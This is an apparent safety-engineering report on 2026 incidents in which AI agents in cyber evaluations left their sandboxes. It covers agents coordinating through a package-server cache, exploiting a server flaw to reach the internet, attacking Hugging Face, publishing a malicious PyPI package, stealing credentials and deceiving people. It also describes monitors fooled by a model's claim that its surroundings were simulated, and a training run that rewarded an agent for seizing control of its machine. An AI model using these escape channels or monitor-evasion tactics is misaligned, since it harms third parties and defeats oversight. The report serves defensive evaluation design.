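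The study covers only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. It therefore leaves out the notes in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions.

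The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors. That model had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a stored copy of the board, which OpenAI estimates holds at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory in that period. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on judgement about what each agent was doing, so it is safer to read it as "more than half".

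### What needed a software flaw

The agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one flaw of this type in Artifactory. A user could make the server send requests to any address and could see the replies. The entry rates the severity as medium, 6.5 out of 10. That may be fair for an ordinary company whose staff can browse the web anyway. In an evaluation environment, the same flaw can let an agent get past the main barrier between it and the outside world, so evaluators can't rely on general severity ratings to decide what to fix first.

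Agents did not need to exploit a flaw to leave messages in either May or July. Wijk and colleagues noted that agents could create the folders with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, and that Artifactory is not designed to hide users' activity from one another. Agents first became aware of one another when they saw which packages others had fetched.

A few hours before the main board appeared, some agents had found another way to communicate. They requested web pages with invented names, and Artifactory stored those names in its cache, where other agents could read them. A read request can therefore work as a write if the service keeps a record of it that others can see. An evaluator who only checks whether agents can upload files would miss this channel.

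Patching can fix a flaw, but the message board used ordinary features that were working as designed. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and cites OpenAI's move to a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs are valuable to JFrog's other customers, who need a server that fetches packages, but less valuable to an evaluator whose agents got out again in about the same time.

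There will also be more flaws. JFrog published another one on 25 August that allowed unauthorised outside requests, and a critical one on 28 August that could give an attacker administrator access. By September, attackers were reportedly exploiting the second, according to the Canadian government's Cyber Centre in *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Artifactory may be no worse than similar products, but few companies expose a package server to thousands of skilled attackers on their own network, and JFrog estimated that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours.

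Closing the outside connection would have protected Hugging Face the most. The agents could still have left one another notes, but they could not have used the flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Closing only the message board would have protected Hugging Face less reliably, because an individual agent could still find a way out. It would probably have made the attack smaller, though, since one agent found the credentials and hundreds of others built on that discovery. Wijk and colleagues thought the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

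The message board mattered more for OpenAI's own systems and for the evaluation itself, because agents could have used it to trade answers and recruit one another even if the server had no outside connection. On 9 July, agents also used a flaw to replace a trusted disk image in the cache with one they controlled, in an attempt to get the evaluation to load it as a target. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it. If the attempt had worked, the agents would have been breaking into a target they had made themselves, and a pass would not have shown that they could break into the intended one.

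### Other ways to supply packages

Kletz's principles suggest several alternatives to a shared server that fetches packages on demand.

| Design | Principle | Messages between runs | Route to the internet through the store | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built into the sandbox image | Minimise | Removed | Removed | Someone has to foresee what agents will need |
| Read-only snapshot with no outside connection | Substitute | Removed, if agents leave no visible trace | Removed | Storage, ageing packages and failed installations |
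| Disposable store for each run | Moderate | Removed, if the stores are truly separate | Still open if the store fetches from outside | More computing and slower starts |
| No common credential | Minimise | Still open if agents can write to a shared area | Still open | Issuing and retiring many credentials |
| Fewer services and features | Simplify | Depends on what remains | Depends on what remains | Less convenience and more preparation |

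An image is the template from which each sandbox starts. If it already contains the packages, the environment needs no package server. Staff still have to download the packages from the internet, but they do this on another machine before any agent is running. This approach suits capture-the-flag tasks with a predictable set of tools better than open-ended tasks, where a small selection of packages can hint at the solution. The images also take up more space, and staff have to rebuild and retest them whenever a package changes.

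A read-only snapshot, a stored copy of a large set of packages on a machine with no outside connection, can offer a much wider choice. The agents do not need write permission because nothing new has to be fetched.

Artifactory has an offline mode in which it serves only what it already holds. According to JFrog's *Handling Offline Scenarios*, such a mode is common in military and financial institutions with separate secured networks. However, an administrator can turn the mode off with a checkbox, and OpenAI's agents became administrators more than once. An evaluator should therefore also remove the machine's own route to the internet, so that Artifactory stays offline even if an agent changes the setting.

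Filtering what the server may fetch is a weaker measure for the same reason. Artifactory lets its operator list which packages to include or exclude, but JFrog's *Remote Repositories* warns that these rules do not apply to administrators.

A snapshot's main drawbacks are storage, upkeep and failed installations. Packages go out of date, and an agent that asks for a missing one gets an error. Some agents will respond to errors by probing the environment, as the one with the Google Drive links did. The evaluator can reduce the problem by recording failed requests where no agent can read them and adding reasonable packages before the next batch of runs. An old snapshot can help in a cyber test by leaving out later versions of the target software that would reveal how the developers fixed the flaw.

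Some tasks require an agent to upload packages as well as install them. Each run of such a task can have its own package store, which the evaluator deletes afterwards. The agent can still write a note there, but no other agent will read it. On METR's platform, for example, the store could be one of the containers that a sandbox can reach by default.

Full copies for each of tens of thousands of runs would be expensive and slow to start. Instead, all the runs could share one read-only snapshot, with each run keeping only its own additions in a private area. Deleting the private area destroys evidence, so the evaluator should first save a copy where the agents can't reach it. This design protects other runs but not outsiders. If each disposable store fetches packages from the internet, agents have many indirect routes out instead of one, and those that get out can leave messages on a public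 website, as AISI's agents did on GitHub.

Individual credentials would help an evaluator trace an action to a run and cut that run off without stopping the rest. They alone would not have prevented the message board, because agents with separate logins can still write to the same place. Each credential would also have to be limited to its own run's area and expire when the run ends. Issuing thousands of credentials requires another system, which can fail and interrupt evaluations.

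Removing the login altogether can make a server more or less safe, depending on what it holds and whether agents can change it. JFrog's *Security Configuration* recommends against anonymous access because it can expose existing repositories and ones that staff add later. In response to a 2024 flaw that let attackers plant malicious files in Artifactory's cache, BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* advised users to disable anonymous access or remove anonymous users' permission to write to the cache. But if a server holds only public packages and agents can't change anything on it, they don't need a credential, and removing the login leaves none for them to steal or upgrade.

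Having fewer services and features would have prevented much of what happened at OpenAI. The agents exploited Artifactory's system for renewing credentials, its support for add-on scripts and its handling of Ruby packages and disk images. A plain file server has none of these features. But without a full repository manager, which handles many package formats in one place, staff have to prepare an index for each format themselves. An evaluator who needs the repository manager can at least switch off the features the tasks don't use, although an administrator could switch them back on.

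For most cyber evaluations, the best choice is probably a read-only snapshot with no outside connection, plus the most common packages in the image. This closes both routes and mainly requires storage and preparation. The evaluator should still test it with two sandboxes. Staff can try to upload a file, create a folder, edit a label and request an invented name from one sandbox, then check whether any of it is visible from the other. As in a connection test, they should try every credential an agent could find.

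### What OpenAI removed and what it guarded

OpenAI's first repairs did not remove the hazard. After discovering the attack, the company made much more extensive changes. The table groups the main measures that affected shared services and network access.

| Measure | When | Removes or guards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the known flaw and restricted requests to Artifactory | 5–6 July | Guards |
| Took the common credential out of new runs | 5–6 July | Removes the credential, but agents could still write without one |
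| Stopped ExploitGym from running | From 19 July | Removes the activity, and the measurement with it |
| Removed Artifactory from the research environment | After 20 July | Removes the store and the route through it |
| Deleted private links between the sandboxes and the web cache | From 20 July | Removes those links |
| Denied all outgoing connections at first | From 20 July | Close to removal, but an administrator could reverse it |
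| Required a small virtual machine around every sandbox | From 20 July | Guards |
| Added a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk runs | Longer-term plan | Guards |

Removing Artifactory is the clearest case of inherent safety here. It protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it ended the message board without anyone having to detect messages. However, agents could no longer install packages through it. OpenAI has since also expanded its monitoring, which helps protect any remaining access.

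OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. They may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research runs can get permission for that service to fetch live pages. The rule for high-risk runs is sound, but the arrangement could recreate the old problem if both groups use the same server. A high-risk agent that found a flaw in the server might be able to use the live connection intended for others. Agents with live access might also be able to leave material in the cache for agents without it. Separate servers would prevent both, provided that the one for high-risk runs has no outside connection. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that its sandboxes can still reach, but these measures offer very different degrees of protection.

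Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Later that month OpenAI reported that the changes had brought significant costs and delays, with some research resuming slowly and other projects still waiting for upgrades. It has not separated the cost of removing Artifactory from that of its other measures, which included pausing some training. The reported costs are therefore of little use for estimating what an evaluator would spend on building a read-only package server from the start.

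## Task design, instructions and the model's own restraint

Closed connections and separate servers limit what an agent can reach. The evaluator also writes the task and the prompt, which affect how often an agent tries to reach something it shouldn't. In layer of protection analysis, this rate is the initiating event frequency. Lowering it means each protective layer is needed less often, but it doesn't close any open routes.

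### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), whose 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some flaws may not allow such an attack, and they had no known solution for many of the tasks.

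After the incident, OpenAI checked its internal results and found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The association is very strong, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks drove the agents out of scope. "Never solved" also covers tasks that are possible but very hard. Time could also explain the association, because an agent stops working once it solves its task, while one that can't solve it may have hours left in which to find the board. OpenAI's other finding also suggests that time matters. The chance of joining the board could rise with an agent's reasoning effort, which is how much text it may generate while thinking, and OpenAI had set some of these budgets far above those in its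 products. To separate the effects of impossibility and time, an evaluator would have to assign solvable and unsolvable tasks at random, with the same limits for both.

Models also differ in how they react to a task they think is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' runs, some agents that judged a flaw unexploitable looked for new ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped.

At AISI, a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within scope. Some prompts for the harder range contained the instructions for the easier one, according to a reader who summarized the technical report in a comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The reader also quotes a line encouraging agents to try other methods if the first failed. But AISI found that agents left scope in some runs even when they had everything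 they needed to solve the task, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the target became unavailable. In one, the environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. In the other, the January incident, the agent accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that another machine was using. Claude Opus 4.7 still had its target, but in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag before it came across the real company.

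### Making sure a task can be solved

Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Unsolvable or misspecified tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that included broken tasks.

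The most convincing check is to have a script carry out a stored solution in the real environment, using only what the prompt supplies. This restriction matters because some of the prompts for AISI's range were wrong even though the range was solvable. During the run, the evaluation program can keep checking that the target responds, and end the run if it doesn't. It can also compare settings before the run starts. Comparing two numbers could have caught the problem in Anthropic's evaluation, where the agent could run for longer than its target did.

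These measures resemble two of Kletz's principles, moderation and simplification. A solvable task moderates the conditions under which a capable model operates. Generating the prompt and the network from one configuration file simplifies the design, because nobody has to keep two descriptions of the range in agreement. Neither measure removes the hazard. An agent with a solvable task can still attack third-party systems if its connection is open.

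The check is hardest to apply to the most difficult tasks, because there may be no known solution to store. Wang and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since a model can't have memorised an unpublished solution. A private solution would keep that advantage, but an expert would have to write it. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks avoid the problem because they come from a collection of attacks that had already worked. Evaluators can also use earlier results to identify feasible tasks. *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can build attacks from compiled programs alone, examines the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, so that infeasible tasks aren't mistaken for limitations of the agents.

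Dropping every unsolved task would exclude too much from a test of what the next model can do. The best agent in the ExploitGym study solved 157 tasks within two hours, but agents solved 239 across all the experiments, so at least 82 of the tasks the best agent failed were solvable. An evaluator could keep the tasks not yet shown to be solvable as a separate set, run them only where there is no route outside, and expect more escape attempts.

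The names used in a scenario also need checking. When Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's transcript and asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, the model answered yes 75 percent of the time. Its reasons were that the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. A reserved domain name would have prevented that confusion, but company names are only part of the problem. AISI's agent found its victim by searching for words connected with the range. Claude Mythos 5 read in the scenario's documents that one of the target's users regularly installed a particular Python package, and found that the package's name was unregistered on PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether uploading that package was the intended solution. If it was, the environment needed a simulated package library.

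### A way to stop, and a time limit

In the January incident, the agent recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software made the command fail. The agent tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine. A stop command therefore needs to be tested before the evaluation, just as the blocks on network connections do.

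Anthropic measured the value of a working exit by resampling, which means changing something in a transcript, running the model again from that point and having another model grade what it does. They took the run in which the target had shut down and added an instruction that if the environment had failed, the agent could end the task without penalty by using a certain command and giving a valid reason. When resumed from the point where it discovered the shutdown, the model always took the exit within four turns. When resumed from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it took the exit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

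This is much better evidence than the incidents, because the researchers chose what to change. It still comes from one transcript of one model, with another model simulating the environment's responses. The drop to 40 percent suggests that designers should tell the agent about the exit from the start.

An exit can also hide ability if agents take it too readily. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and its runs averaged 14 minutes, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 and its runs averaged 67 minutes. After a run ends, an evaluator can check the agent's reason for exiting. If the target was down, the run doesn't count. If the target was working, the evaluator can record that the agent gave up, rather than that it tried everything and failed, and start a fresh attempt.

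A limit on run length gives an agent less time to stray from its task, but it can also keep the test from measuring the agent's full ability. Wang and colleagues gave agents two hours per task and repeated the test with six hours for two models. Opus 4.6 found nearly all its solutions within 30 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was still finding more well after two hours, with no clear plateau, so the shorter limit understated its ability. The right limit therefore depends on the model. A short limit most understates the ability of the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous to leave running.

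Going by Anthropic's timelines of the three runs it analysed in depth, a cap of 700 actions would have ended the session before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, before the internal research model broke into a neighbouring system and before Opus 4.7 found the real company. Mythos 5 had already reached the internet by its thirtieth action, however. Nobody would have known in advance to choose 700, and a more capable agent might do the same things in 100. A cap reduces exposure, much as a smaller stock of hazardous material does, but no one can calculate how much harm an agent could do within it.

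### Rules and statements of fact

Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and none listed the systems in scope. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

The two sentences have different effects if somebody has left a connection open. Suppose an agent that has read the second sentence gets a reply from a real website. Either the prompt is wrong or the website is simulated, and the agent can carry on with its task only if it assumes the website is simulated. It has broken no rule, because the prompt contained none. An agent that has read the first sentence is breaking a rule whether the website is real or simulated, so it doesn't have to work out which.

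That helps because the models were bad at working out whether a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, and they judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. Recognising them might not have been enough. When the researchers strengthened the evidence just before the model committed to its PyPI plan, the share of resamples in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22 percent of cases.

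Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, and its behavior depended on whether access was permitted. It went on to interact with the company's site in about 69 percent of resamples from the unedited transcript. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed this rate (67 percent). A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. An operator's note prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

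Instructions also lose their effect over time. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope near points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Share of resamples in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. In a run of 30 hours, the opening prompt may be more than a thousand turns back. An evaluator could, with little effort, have the scaffold repeat the scope after every action. The experiment suggests this could help, but it tested single reminders at critical moments, and a reminder may have less effect once the model has seen it a thousand times.

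The wording of instructions can also leave gaps. Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. AISI had named some systems as out of scope, which left the status of everything else unclear. The reminder in Anthropic's experiment instead allowed only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task. That leaves much less room for interpretation, though still some. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really attacking the registry.

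### How much restraint a model has

An instruction protects outsiders only if the model follows it. To measure this across models, Anthropic used an AI auditor to stage two kinds of task in simulated environments. The first was a capture-the-flag task with no solution within its stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The second was ordinary coding and data work that an agent could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

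| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but on the capture-the-flag task they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The drop in the rate of harmful runs from 82 to 31 percent is also a reduction by a factor of less than three, while process engineers expect even a simple safeguard to cut accidents by a factor of ten.

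The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. In another scenario, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of these models attacked, not even Mythos 5, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs. An evaluator therefore can't apply a model's rate from one kind of task to another.

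The rates are also hard to interpret outside a simulation. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raises them. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Bad behaviour confined to simulations would be fairly harmless, but Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when it was on the real internet. The rates could also be too low, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The same uncertainty applies to the finding by Järviniemi and colleagues that other models attack out of scope in similar scenarios, because those scenarios were also staged.

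After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models try to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. To test how much the setup around a model matters, it compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness (the surrounding program) of Codex, its coding product. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce attempts to less than 1 percent of the baseline.

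A hundredfold reduction would be worth as much as two simple safeguards. But the figure is relative to a baseline, so the share of runs that still go wrong depends on how many did before. If half the runs had gone out of bounds before, just under one in 200 might still do so, and 20,000 runs could produce nearly 100 attempts. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. It also tested the new setup in runs built for the purpose, without a busy message board where other agents were already trading stolen credentials.

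The rest of a model's restraint comes from training, which an outside evaluator doesn't control. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them and now considers leaving them out a mistake. OpenAI discovered that some of its training had rewarded the opposite behaviour. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time from there and received a positive reward.

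### Whether instructions hide ability

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have reason to be wary of restrictions. A prompt full of prohibitions may make a model overly cautious, and the evaluator would then mistake caution for inability. ExploitGym offers some support for this concern, since GPT-5.4 refused 36 of its tasks on safety grounds even with the developers' filters off. Protective measures can also reduce a score to zero. With OpenAI's default filters on and the default prompt, GPT-5.5 never got beyond reconnaissance, and the filters stopped 88 percent of runs before the agent used any tools.

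A scope rule is much narrower than a filter of that kind. It limits where the agent may attack, but not how hard it may attack the target. Actions outside the scope add little to the intended measurement. According to the reader's summary under Schneier's post, Mythos 5 didn't capture the flag in any of the AISI runs in which it took unsanctioned action. Those actions did reveal a skill at deceiving people. Evaluators would want to know about that skill, but they can test for it with simulated people.

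An evaluator can easily check this objection by running tasks with known solutions in an environment with no route to the outside, and comparing how many the model solves with and without the scope rule. OpenAI's comparison would be more useful if it included this figure, because a prompt that stops nearly all break-out attempts may also stop some legitimate work. If the two solve rates are close, the evaluator can keep the rule. If the rule lowers the score, the evaluator can report both rates and use the higher one as the estimate of maximum ability.

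Runs without the rule need the most reliable isolation, because the agent has one less reason to stay within scope. Evaluators' belief that an environment is sealed is a weak reason to leave the rule out, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that theirs was.

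## What monitoring caught, missed and can be expected to catch

If a route is open and the agent doesn't restrain itself, outsiders are protected only if somebody notices and steps in. The evaluator has to record what the agent does, detect that something is wrong, interpret what it means, decide what to do and stop the run. If any of these five steps fails, the agent keeps going.

In 2026 evaluators failed at different steps. The table compares the incidents, with OpenAI's times in Greenwich time.

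| Case | First harmful act | First alert | Decision | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first package server | 26 June: agents became administrators | 27 June | Staff advised that the run need not stop | 5 July: staff took the server offline after it had crashed |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 9 July: agents ran commands in an outside application | 19 July, 12:03 | Stop | 19 July, 17:37: staff began ending runs |
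| AISI | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Stop | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | January | None during the run | None | The run used up its budget |
| Anthropic, six other runs | Before the July search | None during the runs | None | No alert ended them |

Choosing when each delay starts involves some judgement. OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' exposed credentials on 26 May, and counting that as harm would make the company's delay longer.

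### Detected, understood and left running

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment: something was testing many machines for services that would respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Detection and diagnosis had worked, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their own activity crashed it.

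OpenAI has not explained the advice, but ExploitGym rewards agents for breaking into things, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working normally. The responders needed a rule about which findings require a stop. OpenAI is now writing one. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the finding of 27 June would have qualified as both.

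The finding also doesn't seem to have reached the leaders responsible for incident response, who still didn't know about the message board when the server went down in July. The rebuild dealt with the software flaw, but agents could still write to the server.

The alert that finally led staff to stop the runs came on 19 July, but they didn't begin stopping them until more than five and a half hours later. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and other credentials, from the cloud service where they were managed, broke out of a container onto the host machine and created a new administrator account. Some of the secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so with more time the agents might have been able to interfere with the system meant to detect them.

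Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by task or agent type.

Hugging Face had cut off the agents six days before OpenAI's alert. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not suspect its own agents until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that they had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

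### An hour, after three days

AISI was slow to detect its incident but responded quickly once it did. The agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, and AISI did not detect this until the morning of 28 July, when its security team got an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

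The hour is a good result for the people on duty that morning, but the three days before it mattered much more to the outsiders, because agents were writing to them under false names during that time.

AISI was also lucky in what triggered the alert. The agent was using Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions, and Tor traffic stands out on almost any network. Most of the agent's other activity was visits to a popular website it was allowed to use. AISI acknowledged that its general security monitoring found the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It made real-time monitoring one of three changes required before it resumed its highest-risk evaluations.

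A monitor of that kind has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, so it needs the scope of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give the scope to the monitor as well as the agent, and to have the monitor watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had no live alert for any of its four incidents. Its July search of 141,006 runs found three of them. The AI agent used for the search overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January, and Anthropic came across that set only in August while gathering material for METR. A better detector would not have caught the January incident, because nobody had checked those transcripts.

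The later review of about 481 million transcripts also covered training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents that worked for other agents. A first scan selected 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2 percent, and Claude read only those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

That is fairly reassuring, though the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like. The first scan also selected for internet access, so a run in which agents only left notes for one another on an internal server might not have reached the second stage.

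False alarms are also a problem for searches on this scale, because real cases are so rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts it read, people would have had to go through about 9,200 harmless transcripts to find the seven from the incidents.

An after-the-fact review can't undo what the agents did. In the January incident, the agent took credentials from somebody else's system, read one person's private information and changed settings to make the system easier to get into. Anthropic found this about seven months later and notified the owner, who could then repair the system. Until then, the owner had no reason to check the settings, and anyone else could have taken advantage of them. A review can also lead to an apology for the records that Claude Opus 4.7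 deleted, and perhaps to their restoration from a backup, but it can't undo the attack on the company.

Speeding up the review helps only a little. PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in under an hour, but by then 15 machines had installed it. A nightly search of transcripts would have been too late to prevent any of these installations, though it could have caught the January incident before the agents in the other six runs got online.

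### Replaying the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both checked whether their newer monitors would have caught them. Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which block an action and end the run, catch the behaviour reliably, but it did not publish a detection rate.

Anthropic gave more detail about monitors built for other purposes. One is the auto mode in Claude Code, its programming product, which checks each action before it runs and denies those that look dangerous. Another, an offline monitor, reads transcripts later and looks mainly for sabotage.

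| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor, without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Mythos 5 had written repeatedly in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor accepted this as true. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged half of the actions. By contrast, the internal research model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

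An evaluator could run two monitors, one that sees everything and one that sees only actions, and investigate when either raises a flag. That would have worked in these three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's figures don't include how often either monitor flags a harmless run.

The missing false-alarm rates matter a lot because a monitor that flags every run will catch every incident. Anthropic also tried the classifiers that protect its released models. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), while reading the instructions, before the agent had done anything. They would have stopped all three incidents, but also every other run of the same evaluation, because they are meant to block hacking and the evaluation consists of hacking.

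In a run of many hundreds of actions, the 1 percent figure still amounts to several flags. Anthropic counts the case as a probable miss, presumably because runs where nothing is wrong also produce scattered flags at that rate. Whether a monitor catches an incident therefore depends partly on how many flags it takes to get a person's attention.

OpenAI made the stronger claim that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first got internal data out of Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. That would have been a real improvement on 19 July. But agents had been back on the internet since 8 July, and on 9 July they ran commands in someone's application hosted with Modal, a cloud computing company, so the page might have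 come too late to prevent this.

That claim is also only about detection. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and it made no difference. The company has therefore also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. A pause after an hour would have come soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took nearly 13 hours to spread from a single worker to several clusters, but too late to prevent the installations from PyPI.

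All of these tests benefited from hindsight. Anthropic replayed three incidents, and OpenAI noted that its reviews had got better at recognising this kind of behaviour because it now knew what to look for. A replay also can't fully reproduce a live encounter, because the agent would have reacted to the monitor. In a limited number of trials, Anthropic resumed runs from the point where auto mode would have denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after the denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and auto mode denied it again.

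Unannounced drills would be better evidence. An evaluator could have a test agent harmlessly go outside its permitted scope at a random time, against a machine the evaluator owns, and measure how long the run continues afterwards. Repeated drills would give a failure rate for the whole monitoring process, including the human response. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. This is a good start, but a probe that doesn't require a person to respond would not have revealed the problem of 27 June.

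### Alarms in a control room

Oil and chemical companies have long experience of operators being unable to use working alarms. On 24 July 1994, lightning storms disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant. A valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up where it should not have been. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons then escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

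According to the British safety regulator's investigation, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. Some of the alarms concerned the danger, but the operators had no practical way to pick them out.

Milford Haven influenced British guidance on alarm systems, especially Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, first issued in 1999. Under that guidance, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation, and up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset are manageable. Every alarm should also have a defined response, so a condition that requires no action from the operator should not trigger one.

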